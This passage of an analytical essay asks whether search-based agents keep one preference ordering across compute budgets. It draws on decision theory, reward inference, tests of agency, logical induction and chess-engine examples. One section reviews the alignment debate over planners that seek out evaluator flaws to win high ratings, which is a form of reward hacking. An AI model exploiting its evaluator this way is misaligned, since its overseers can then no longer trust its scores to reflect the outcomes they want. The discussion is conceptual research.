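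But the "stable" ordering depends on how often each budget occurs. If 70% of decisions use the small budget, the averages are 0.54 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.46 for C. If 30% do, the averages for A and C swap, which reverses the ordering. The errors aren't really noise either, because anyone who knows the budget can predict them exactly.

When choices are noisy, a test of transitivity has to allow for some inconsistency. The most common test is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they also choose x over z at least half the time. Someone can violate this condition without having intransitive preferences.

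*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a student who offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places three times a week. The adviser chooses the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time. She always picks the nearer place, but she teaches in a different building each day.

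| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

Her ranking is transitive every day, and the cycle appears only when the student counts majorities across days. An agent that uses three budgets equally often, and has a different one of these rankings at each, would produce the same cycle.

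Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a test called the triangle inequality,

p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1,

which holds for any mixture of transitive rankings. The adviser just passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another adviser chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. He satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but fails the triangle inequality, with a total of 1.1. No schedule of classrooms could produce his choices. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of data from groups of people, only four violated their model significantly, about as many as chance would produce.

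This test can fail too. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) describes someone who always prefers x to y and y to z, but makes mistakes in 5% of choices between x and y, 5% between y and z, and 25% between x and z. The total is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which breaks the inequality although the underlying preference is transitive and never changes.

Their solution uses response times as well as choices. People tend to make more mistakes and take longer to decide when two options are nearly equal in value, so slow choices are more likely to be mistakes. They conclude that someone prefers x to y if, for every time limit t, the share of all trials in which the person chose x within t is at least as large as the share in which they chose y within t. Assuming that choices between options closer in value take longer, this conclusion holds for a very broad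 class of noise.

One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. But the same person chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials. The response times supported all three preferences, so the cycle was genuine. A second participant's majority choices formed a similar cycle, but the response times left one of the three preferences undetermined, so noise could explain the cycle.

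In the 2024 version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report results for two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 people, who chose repeatedly between lotteries. Of all the loops of options that could form a cycle, the method identified every preference in 21% in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these fully identified loops, 19% and 14% were truly non-transitive. In the most frequent cycles, people accepted several small trade-offs in a row, such as a little less money for a slightly better chance, and then undid them all with one large trade-off in the opposite direction. So even for people, a stable ordering plus noise does not explain every cycle.

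The method would be misleading for the four-option agent. Suppose the small budget takes a second, the large one takes a minute, and each accounts for half of the decisions. Every choice of A over B then takes a second, and every choice of B over A takes a minute. Within any time limit, the agent has chosen A at least as often as B, so the method implies that it prefers A. The same reasoning puts B above C and A above C, which is the small-budget ordering. The minute-long choices count as slow mistakes under this method, but they are slow because the agent had a larger budget, not because the options were close.

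### Options that include the budget

All these readings assume that A after a second of search is the same option as A after a minute. Without that assumption, the reversal disappears. Each of the four options splits into two, such as "A after a small search" and "A after a large search", which makes eight. Every menu contains options from only one budget, so the agent never chooses between the two versions of A, and its choices cannot conflict. One ordering of the eight options can therefore generate all of its choices.

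Seventy strict orderings of the eight option-budget pairs fit the agent's choices. Each must keep the small-budget options in the order A, B, C, D and the large-budget options in the order C, B, A, D, but can interleave the two lists in any way. The agent's behavior doesn't show whether it prefers "A after a small search" to "C after a large search".

The description of the options can include history in the same way. Suppose a program that reuses its search tree makes different moves in the same position in two games. One can say that it chose between "this move after an expected reply" and "that move after an expected reply" in the first game, and between two other options in the second.

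The obvious objection is that any behavior then satisfies transitivity, so satisfying it is no achievement. Even the cycle at a fixed budget becomes consistent if "A when B is the alternative" and "A when C is the alternative" are different options. As Bernheim and Rangel point out, if the description includes every feature of a decision, each option is available in only one decision. Choices then can't contradict each other, but we also can't infer anything about one choice from another.

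The best reply is to allow an option to be redescribed only where the difference matters apart from the act of choosing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing this by imagining that someone else decides on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if someone else picks it, so color belongs in the description of the car. "Chosen by me on Tuesday" stops being true if someone else picks the car, so it is a condition of the choice. They also count hunger as part of the option, since it affects what eating the food will be like.

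A pawn move puts the pawn on the same square whether it was found after a second or a minute, so by this test the description doesn't include the budget. The answer changes when the time itself has consequences. In the simulated laboratory that Barazandeh and colleagues studied, an acceptance after the deadline had the same effect as a rejection, so "accept within two seconds" and "accept after a minute" are different outcomes there, whoever makes the decision. Electricity costs could justify a similar distinction.

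In Go, the description should include the game's history when the rule against repetition could affect which moves are legal, but not when the history only changes how AlphaGo Zero's network evaluates the stones on the board.

The test doesn't settle every case, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line in different places. Someone who includes the budget in the options must explain why the budget matters, beyond saying that the agent chose differently.

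## Whether a planner and its evaluator are one agent

On each of the five readings, the ordering belongs to the agent as a whole. But the planner and the evaluator are separate parts, and the evaluator's ranking of options can differ from the one implied by the whole system's choices. Whether the agent has one ordering therefore depends on which ranking counts as its own, and on whether the system is a single agent.

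### Where the preferences could be

In AlphaZero, the preferences could lie in the game results used as reward during training, in the evaluator's scores, or in the moves the whole program plays. These can rank the same moves differently. Suppose moves A and B both win with correct play, so they tie by game result. The evaluator scores the position after A at 0.70 and the position after B at 0.60, which puts A first. After 1,000 simulations, however, the program plays B because the continuations after B score higher on average.

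How game results are scored and how the evaluator scores positions stay the same at every compute budget, so someone who locates the agent's preferences in either can say that a reversal in its choices never changes them. Both views have problems. AlphaZero stops learning from results after training, so if someone then changed what counts as a win, it would play much as before, except where the search reached the end of the game. The evaluator contributes to every decision, but it only scores positions and doesn't choose moves.

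*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes programs that store a goal as ordinary-language text and pursue it by repeatedly calling a language model. The written goal stays the same when the compute budget changes, although the model may interpret it differently.

In the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings*, nostalgebraist distinguishes the preferences an agent uses to plan from those inferred from what it then does. Suppose an agent likes state C best, then A, then B, and it starts in A and can reach C only through B. If it plans ahead, it moves to B, although it prefers A to B.

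One can say the agent still prefers A to B, because it would choose A if nothing came afterwards. Or one can define its preferences by the moves it makes after planning, in which case it now prefers B to A. nostalgebraist favors the first description, because under the second, every clever new multi-step plan would change the agent's preferences. The same distinction applies to compute budgets. With one step of search the agent stays in A, and with two steps it moves to B. The preferences it plans with are the same at both budgets, but the preferences inferred from its moves reverse.

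In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, a reward function rates a state in itself, a value function rates it by what the agent can achieve from there, and a policy describes what the agent does. AlphaZero's evaluator is a value function. It learned to predict the results of games that the program played with a particular search budget, so its scores already reflect some planning. Training with a different budget might have produced different scores.

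Several commenters on the post argue that preferences should concern something other than momentary states. One proposes that they concern whole histories of the world. On this view, the agent prefers "a short time in B, then C" to "A forever", so its move to B follows its preferences. nostalgebraist objects that people don't have ready-made preferences between complete histories and have to work them out from preferences about the events within them. The commenter replies that one can group histories that differ only in details the agent doesn't care about. Another commenter proposes that preferences concern the state of the world at a particular future time. This suits chess, where losing a queen doesn't matter if the player wins the game.

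A third commenter describes an agent that holds a voucher for A, redeemable on a fixed date. Someone offers to swap it for a voucher for B, for a small fee. If the agent prefers B on that date and knows of no later offers, it should accept, or its preference for B has no clear meaning. But if it expects A to be easier than B to exchange for C, which it likes even more, it can reasonably keep A. An observer can therefore infer the agent's preference from its choice only if they know what it expects to happen next.

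### Many goals fit the same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little behavior alone reveals about goals. They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. "Planner" has a broader meaning here than elsewhere, because p includes every bias and mistake that comes between the goal and the action. A pair fits the observed policy π if

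p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. Since π already specifies what the person would do in every situation, further observation can't help an observer identify the person's reward function.

Choosing the simplest pair does not reliably rule out strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that three strange pairs are about as simple as any that fit.

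| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows π | 0 for every action |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else |

A short program can construct each of these pairs from π. Any other pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than these.

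Simplicity doesn't distinguish a pair from the pair with both signs reversed, either. If p and R produce π, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of the reward before applying p. An assistant that inferred −R would work towards whatever the person wants least.

In the last step of the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair people would call reasonable is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable pair would have to include that difference.

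This step is less convincing for a chess engine. The engine's code may be close to the shortest description of how it plays, so the intended pair could be about as simple as the strange ones. Simplicity then wouldn't help choose between them. A programmer can also read the code and see which number the search maximizes, but the code may not show whether that number is the goal itself or an estimate of something else, such as the chance of winning.

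### What several budgets can reveal

Suppose a robot at a fork can go left or right. The left path has a sign for A after one step but ends at B two steps later. The right path has a sign for B but ends at A. The robot's evaluator treats the signs as accurate, so a one-step search relies on them, while a three-step search finds where the paths end.

A robot that goes left at a fork may want A and search badly, looking only one step ahead, or want B and search well, looking three steps ahead. These two robots would behave identically at every fork of this kind, but an observer can distinguish them by changing their compute budget.

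| Robot | Choice with one step of search | Choice with three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wants A, takes the path that looks best | Left | Right |
| Wants B, takes the path that looks best | Right | Left |
| Wants B, takes the path that looks worst | Left | Right |

If the robot goes left with one step of search and right with three, the observer can rule out that it wants B and takes the path that looks best. For this, the observer must know how far the robot looks ahead and assume that its goal stays the same. To conclude that the robot doesn't want B, the observer must also assume that it takes the path that looks best to it. Otherwise, a robot that wants B and always takes the worst-looking path fits the behavior equally well, and observing it at more search budgets can't rule it out.

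Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also applies when the budget varies. If we treat the budget as part of the situation, the policy specifies a choice at each budget, and a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce this policy too. Observing several budgets therefore helps only if the observer has already restricted the possible planners. Jacob and colleagues restricted them by assuming a particular kind of search, which let them infer budgets and goals together.

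More search does not always bring an agent's choices closer to its goal. In Nguyen and Ramanujan's artificial games, UCT often chose losing moves more frequently as its budget grew. An observer who treated the choices made with a larger budget as better evidence of UCT's goal could conclude that it was trying to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the additional assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake, which observation alone can't establish. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

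### Tests of agency

Researchers have long disagreed about what an agent is. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes two notions that Wooldridge and Jennings proposed in 1995. The weak notion requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the environment, and initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as beliefs and intentions. AlphaZero's evaluator returns scores only when the planner calls it, so it lacks the initiative both notions require and is at most part of an agent.

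The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test depends on what predicts behavior best. An observer can take the "intentional stance", treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, or the "physical stance", using the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "it turns on the heating when the room is cold" and "it wants the room to be warm" are about equally simple. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that beliefs and desires predict the behavior of language agents.

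Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. A device is something best described by its reactions to inputs, and an agent is something best described by a goal. If both are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a system is an agent is

P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)].

They tested this on an object moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Their devices react to whatever is in front of them and to their own last move. Their agents try to reach one of the balloons by the best route, with some rate of error. The table shows the negative logarithm of a path's probability under each description, so higher numbers mean worse explanations. A difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

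| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

In another run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Treating the object as an agent with a fixed goal explained this much worse than treating it as a device (92.1 compared with 64.5, where lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent's goal to change during the run, its figure fell to 30.3. They describe the probability as subjective, and the result depends on which goals and reactions the observer considers.

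### Three hard cases

These tests are for determining whether something is an agent, not how many agents there are. An observer can extend them by checking whether assuming one goal predicts the behavior as well as assuming two.

Two different planners can use the same evaluator. Performance collapsed when Hamrick and colleagues kept MuZero's network but replaced its Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search. "It wants to solve the puzzle" predicts much of what the original version does in Sokoban, but much less of what the breadth-first version does. By Dennett's test, the original could therefore count as an agent with that goal while the breadth-first version does not. The test doesn't require a planner. Orseau and colleagues note that one network in AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, plays well without any search. "It wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description of that network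 than a list of its weights.

A planner can also receive a new evaluator. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score in a chess engine, the same planner tries to lose, and any behavioral test would show a new goal. If the programmer only raises the value of a bishop from 3 to 3.2, the engine trades pieces differently but still tries to win. An observer who takes the intentional stance would say that the engine's beliefs have changed but its desire has not. No rule defines winning for a reward model that scores essays, so a similar adjustment could be either a new belief about good writing or a new taste.

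Suppose the robot faces the fork 20 times with the same planner and evaluator but two search budgets. It goes left the first ten times, with one step of search, and right the next ten times, with three steps. The table applies Orseau and colleagues' formulas to this sequence, with devices that ignore their last move. The last row extends Orseau and colleagues' agent model to limited search.

| Description | Probability of the 20 choices |
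|---|---|
| Agent that plans perfectly but makes random errors | 1 in 3,879,876 |
| Device that ignores the budget | 1 in 3,879,876 |
| Device that reacts to the budget | 1 in 121 |
| Agent that looks only as far ahead as its budget allows | 1 in 21 |

An observer who doesn't know about the budgets finds an exact tie between agent and device. An observer who knows the budgets finds an 85% probability that the robot is an agent with one goal throughout. But if the observer assumes perfect planning and lets the goal change, the robot appears to want B for ten rounds and then A.

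Even the observer who knows the budgets can't tell which goal the robot has. The formulas allow any error rate from 0% to 100%, so a robot with goal B that always errs is as likely as one with goal A that never errs.

### Pursuing the ratings or the things rated

Since 2022, AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have debated what a planner pursues when it searches for whatever its evaluator rates highly. Some argue that it pursues high ratings rather than the things the evaluator rates.

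Suppose an evaluator scores drawings of bridges for strength, and a planner searches for the drawing with the highest score. In a large enough set of drawings, some score highly only because of a flaw in the evaluator. A planner that only maximizes the score would not reject them. An engineer who wants strong bridges might use the same evaluator, but would discard such a drawing on learning why it scored so well. On this view, the planner and the evaluator work against each other, because the planner looks for drawings that the evaluator overrates, and the evaluator has to avoid overrating them.

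One reply is that a score can be wrong only by some other standard. The system's builders care about bridges, so they can say that the evaluator overrates a drawing. If the system has no standard beyond the score, it has no internal conflict, and one can describe it as a single agent with an odd goal. Some defenders of the argument accept this for systems that can't reflect on their own evaluator.

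Other critics separate how a system is built from what its plans are about. People also think of options and judge them, but most aren't trying to produce favorable judgments in their own heads. By these critics' stricter definition, an agent pursues ratings only if its model of the world includes its evaluator and it plans to get a high score from that evaluator. AlphaZero's search tree contains board positions but not the network that scores them, so the program can't plan to exploit the network's errors. It can still choose positions that the network overrates, because it favors positions with high scores.

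Critics also question whether training an agent to value strong bridges directly would be safer. If its trainers mistakenly reward designs that only look strong, the agent may learn to value the appearance of strength, and a longer search would then serve the wrong value. They add that an evaluator could examine the reasoning behind a plan and reject plans that rely on fooling it. Defenders reply that an agent that maximizes ratings looks for flaws in its own evaluator, so the evaluator has to withstand every plan the agent might find, whereas an agent with slightly wrong values doesn't look for flaws in its own judgment.

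Assuming that a best-of-N system prefers high scores predicts its choice among the available answers at every compute budget, but assuming that it prefers correct answers can become less predictive as N grows. However, the system doesn't pursue ratings in the stricter sense, because it has no model of its evaluator and doesn't plan to influence it.

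## Changing a ranking by thinking, with no new evidence

An agent can keep the same goal and still change its ranking of options, because thinking changes its beliefs about which option serves the goal. Stockfish turned against Kramnik's capture at depth 15 although no piece had moved. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through calculation alone, and illustrated it with computer chess in a 1977 paper. A chess program's scores change in much the same way. Some changes are a sensible response to what the program has just calculated, while others show that it had failed to account for information that was available earlier.

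### Why standard probability theory has no place for it

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an observer who knows which program a computer runs but is unsure of its output. The uncertainty is empirical if the observer has not seen the input, such as the result of a coin toss, and has to go and look. It is logical if the observer knows the input but has not had time to work out the answer, for example whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking can remove logical uncertainty without any new observation. In chess, uncertainty about how a position ends with best play is entirely logical, because the rules and the position determine the result.

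In standard probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, every statement implies it in the logician's sense, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeys the rule must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same argument, a reasoner who accepts the rules of chess must already be certain whether Kramnik's capture loses. The theory assumes logical omniscience, which means the reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. A reasoner who changes a probability from 60% to 20% through calculation alone has broken the rule at least once.

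*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES, 2020) draws the same conclusion, quoting Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who wrote in 1991 that Good's time-limited estimates cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility.

The usual argument for those axioms uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the other person doesn't can arrange a sure win. By that standard, every program with a limited compute budget is irrational, whether or not its choices ever reverse, so we can't use this standard to tell good revisions from bad ones.

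### The predictability test

A more useful requirement concerns what the agent expects of its own later scores. For any option, the present score should equal the average of the scores that more thinking might produce, weighted by how probable each one is:

present score = Σ (probability of a later score) × (that later score).

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. An agent whose scores form a martingale may know that its score will change, but it expects an average change of zero.

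Suppose A scores 0.60 after a short search, and B scores 0.50 at every budget. A longer search either finds a strong reply to A, which lowers A's score to 0.20, or finds none, which raises it to 0.70. The agent knows from past searches how often such replies turn up.

| Chance of finding a strong reply | A's expected later score | Better choice before the longer search |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | A |
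| 50% | 0.45 | B |

If there is a 20% chance that a longer search will make the agent switch to B, A's present score of 0.60 is right. The agent expects to switch in a fifth of such cases but can't tell which ones, so it learns something when a switch happens. If the chance is 50%, the agent should have scored A at 0.45 and chosen B immediately. The longer search then often corrects a mistake that the agent could have avoided by checking its own record.

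The test applies to one fixed option, not to whichever option is ahead. In the 20% case, the agent would switch from A to B after finding the strong reply, so the expected score of its final choice is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66. This rise from 0.60 is the benefit of thinking longer and is not a violation. The optimizer's curse does produce a violation, because the score of an option that ranked first in a noisy search tends to fall when the agent examines it again.

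It takes many decisions to show a drift, since even a well-calibrated agent's score for an option will sometimes drop sharply and reverse a ranking. An agent can also pass the test without being any good. For example, a program that gives every option 0.50 and never changes its scores passes because it has no revisions to predict. A revision counts as predictable only if the agent could have predicted it with the computation it had at the time, so an agent doesn't fail because of a drift that only a much larger search could detect.

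### Odd and even depths in chess

The odd-even effect in chess programs is a clear case of foreseeable revision. In *Alternating scores during ID*, the programmer micron posted the scores that the engine Spandrel gave the starting position at depths 1 to 20. Scores are in pawns, and positive scores favor White, who moves first.

| Depth | Score | Preferred first move |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.20 | c4 |
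| 8 | 0.04 | c4 |
| 9 | 0.22 | d4 |
| 10 | 0.04 | d4 |
| 11 | 0.20 | e3 |
| 12 | 0.08 | e3 |
| 13 | 0.24 | e4 |
| 14 | 0.06 | e4 |

Over all 20 depths, the score rose at every step to an odd depth and fell at every step to an even depth, except from 15 to 16, where it stayed level. It averaged 0.23 at odd depths and 0.07 at even ones. Anyone who has seen a few of these scores can predict whether the next one will be higher or lower, and the program could make the same prediction.

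Laurie, in *Asymmetrical evaluation*, reported the same pattern in another program, whose score went from −0.65 at depth 6 to −0.23, −0.91 and −0.52 at depths 7, 8 and 9. Another programmer, Stan Arts, replied that a move usually improves a position, and that the searching side has made one more move than its opponent after an odd number of plies but the same number after an even number. The effect fades when a program searches some lines deeper than others, because the final positions then fall on both odd and even plies.

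The remedy is to add a small bonus, which the program was leaving out, for the side whose turn it is. Some programs do this, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Tempo*. The bonus lowers the score at odd depths, where the opponent is due to move in the final positions, and raises the score at even depths. For Spandrel, a bonus of 0.08 would bring both averages to about 0.15. In reply to micron, Sven Schüle suggested 0.10 to 0.15 in the opening, which fits the wider swings at Spandrel's smallest depths.

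The odd-even effect doesn't change the ranking of moves if it shifts all their scores equally, but it can reverse the ranking when a program compares moves it has searched to different depths. Suppose X is worth 0.10 and Y 0.16, and odd depths add 0.08 to a score while even depths subtract 0.08. If time runs out when the program has searched X to depth 9 but Y only to depth 8, it compares 0.18 with 0.08 and plays X.

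The choice itself can also alternate. Levene and Fenner (2023), in *The phenomenon of decision oscillation*, study minimax with an evaluator that returns random numbers, so only the shape of the tree influences the choice. Suppose White has two moves, and both players always have two options per turn after the first move and three after the second. With many possible scores, their formulas give the following chances of preferring the first move.

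| Depth of search | Chance that minimax prefers the move with two options per turn |
|---|---|
| 2 plies | 60% |
| 3 plies | 44% |
| 4 plies | 62% |

The side that chooses last benefits from having more options. At even depths this is Black, which wants a low score, and at odd depths it is White. The preference therefore alternates with depth, even though the scores contain no information about either move. Levene and Fenner call this decision oscillation. The result shows that depth alone can make a choice alternate, but because a real evaluator is far from random, it doesn't show how often this happens in chess.

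### Drift in language models' reasoning

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the predictability test to six language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4, all since replaced. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, opinions posted for debate on the forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model read the reasoning step by step and rated how strongly each step expressed belief in the claim, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line,

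change in belief = M × (earlier belief) + constant.

If the revisions are unpredictable, M is zero. If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low. With M = 0.10, for example, a belief that starts at 0.8 gains 0.03 more per step than one that starts at 0.5.

M was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned by itself. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Asking the models to challenge their own views lowered the overall average only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072. On the forecasting questions, predictions were less accurate in set-ups with a stronger drift.

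Random errors in the ratings can't easily explain a positive M, because a first rating that is high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which would push M below zero. But a model's opinion might stay the same while its wording becomes firmer as it approaches its conclusion. The ratings would then reflect a change in wording rather than in belief. This is plausible given Datta and colleagues' finding that models often settle on an answer early and keep explaining.

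If reasoning does tend to drift toward a model's first impression, these models change their rankings too rarely. Reasoning that only strengthens a first impression produces the same ranking at small and large compute budgets, so a stable ranking doesn't prove that the judgment is sound.

### Reflection and its exceptions

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stricter relative of the predictability test, which he called Reflection. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, writes it as

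P(H | P′(H) = k) = k,

where P is the agent's probability now and P′ is its probability at some later time. On the supposition that it will later give H a probability of 70%, the agent should give H 70% now.

Averaging this equation over all values of k yields the predictability test, so an agent that satisfies Reflection passes the test, but an agent can also pass without satisfying Reflection. Suppose an agent gives A a 50% chance of success and expects a long search to return an estimate of either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. These average to 50%, so the agent passes. But it also knows that its long searches return estimates that are too extreme, and that A actually succeeds 70% of the time after the high estimate and 30% after the low one. If B has a 20% chance of success, the agent foresees that it will switch from A to B after a low estimate, and it now regards that switch as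 a mistake because A would still be more likely to succeed.

The standard objection to Reflection is that it requires unlimited trust in one's future judgment. Someone who expects to undergo brainwashing or mental decline has good reason not to adopt the resulting beliefs now. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that most of the critics' examples resemble the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) recounts that van Fraassen first defended the principle with a Dutch book that used bets at different times. His 1995 argument does not use a Dutch book.

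More search can also lead to a worse choice. Given how far accuracy fell in Yu and colleagues' tests, a system should not assume that its later choice from 512 answers will be better than its present one. So a foreseeable revision shows that at least one of the two scores, present or later, is wrong, but it doesn't show which. In Spandrel's case both were wrong, and the better estimate lay between them.

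A trader can exploit an agent whose belief revisions are foreseeable, but Rabinowicz denies that this makes the agent's earlier belief irrational. Following David Christensen, he compares the agent to a married couple. A wife who thinks her husband is too skeptical may give a hypothesis H a probability of 75% on the supposition that he gives it 50%. A bookmaker could profit from their disagreement, yet neither spouse need be irrational. The comparison fits less well with the view that a search-based agent has one ordering across budgets, because it treats the agent at each budget as a separate person.

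### Logical induction

The predictability test checks for one pattern, a drift in the agent's own scores. Garrabrant and colleagues generalize it to every pattern that a reasonably fast program could find. They imagine a stock market with a share for each statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. The market's price on day n is the reasoner's probability on that day, so a price of 75 cents means 75%. Each day, a slow process publishes a few more proofs.

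The traders are computer programs that read the day's prices and place orders. Their running time can grow at most polynomially with the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are unbounded. A logical inductor is a market that none of these traders exploits.

Suppose the market prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 by then. From that point it makes 50 cents a day for certain, and after 1,000 days it is $500 ahead. Its gains have no limit, so this market isn't a logical inductor.

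Shares in unproved statements also need a value. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market which paid out only on proof would measure provability rather than truth. Logical induction instead values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the proofs published so far. For example, once someone has proved that P and Q aren't both true, one share of P and one share of Q are together worth at most $1.

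The criterion rules out lasting mistakes that a fast program can recognize. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the market must eventually price "the nth digit is a 7" at about 10 cents. The criterion also rules out foreseeable drift, because a trader could keep profiting by buying before the rise and selling after it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in their "No Expected Net Update" theorem. Over time, a statement's current price comes to match the market's expectation of its later price, which is the predictability test. A companion theorem on self-trust corresponds to Reflection.

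They also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it combines a growing number of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader makes no trades. Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, if a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 or above, which would leave no stable price. The criterion therefore admits only traders whose orders change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

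These guarantees concern only the long run. The market would still be a logical inductor if its prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, because traders could make only a finite profit from a finite number of bad days. The criterion therefore doesn't determine whether a program in a single game was right to reverse after one minute the choice it had made after one second. The algorithm also converges slowly, uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't decide what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task.

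### Bounded inductive rationality

A logical inductor only assigns probabilities. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the idea to choices. Their agent faces a series of menus, and for each one it chooses an option, estimates the reward between 0 and 1, and then receives the actual reward. Its hypotheses are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward.

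In this theory, a rational agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. It must also keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, by taking the actions the hypothesis recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further below the total promised.

Suppose every menu offers a bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0, and a sure payment x that varies from round to round. The agent can't predict the digits better than chance. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can't go on rejecting this hypothesis and must come to estimate at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.50 on average, so the agent must come to estimate at least 0.49,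 and hypotheses that promise 0.499 and so on raise this minimum to 0.50. The agent's estimate is then at least the larger of x and 0.50. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn that much, and it can do that only by taking the sure payment when x is above 0.50 and the bet when x is below.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. In each round, the hypotheses bid the rewards they promise, up to the limit of their wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.90 from the digits loses an average of 0.40 each time it wins, and soon can't afford to bid. A small allowance lets every hypothesis bid again from time to time, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

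The hypotheses could be searches with different budgets. Suppose one follows a short search, predicts a reward of 0.75 and earns 0.76 on average, while another follows a long search, predicts 0.90 and earns 0.70. The agent will learn to distrust the long search. If the long search earned at least 0.90 on average, the agent would learn to follow it. Reflection left open which of two conflicting searches to believe, and here the agent decides by their track records rather than their length.

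The theory by Oesterheld and colleagues applies only where decisions recur and the agent receives rewards. They prove that if some option recognizably guarantees at least a certain amount in each round, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. The agent therefore avoids Dutch books in the limit, though it may choose badly early on. Oesterheld and colleagues also state that no theory can tell an agent how best to spend a given amount of computation, such as ten hours on a particular machine, on every problem it might meet.

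### When the search changes what it scores

Both theories assume a fixed measure of success. A share pays out if its statement is true, and the environment supplies the numerical rewards in the auction. Thinking changes the agent's beliefs about which option will do well by that measure. If thinking changes the measure itself, the theories no longer apply.

Buchanan and Foster estimate that reasoning lowers Llama's aversion to risk, β, enough to switch its choice from a safe portfolio to a risky one. The question already states each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, so the reasoning changes how much risk counts in the choice without uncovering anything new about the portfolios.

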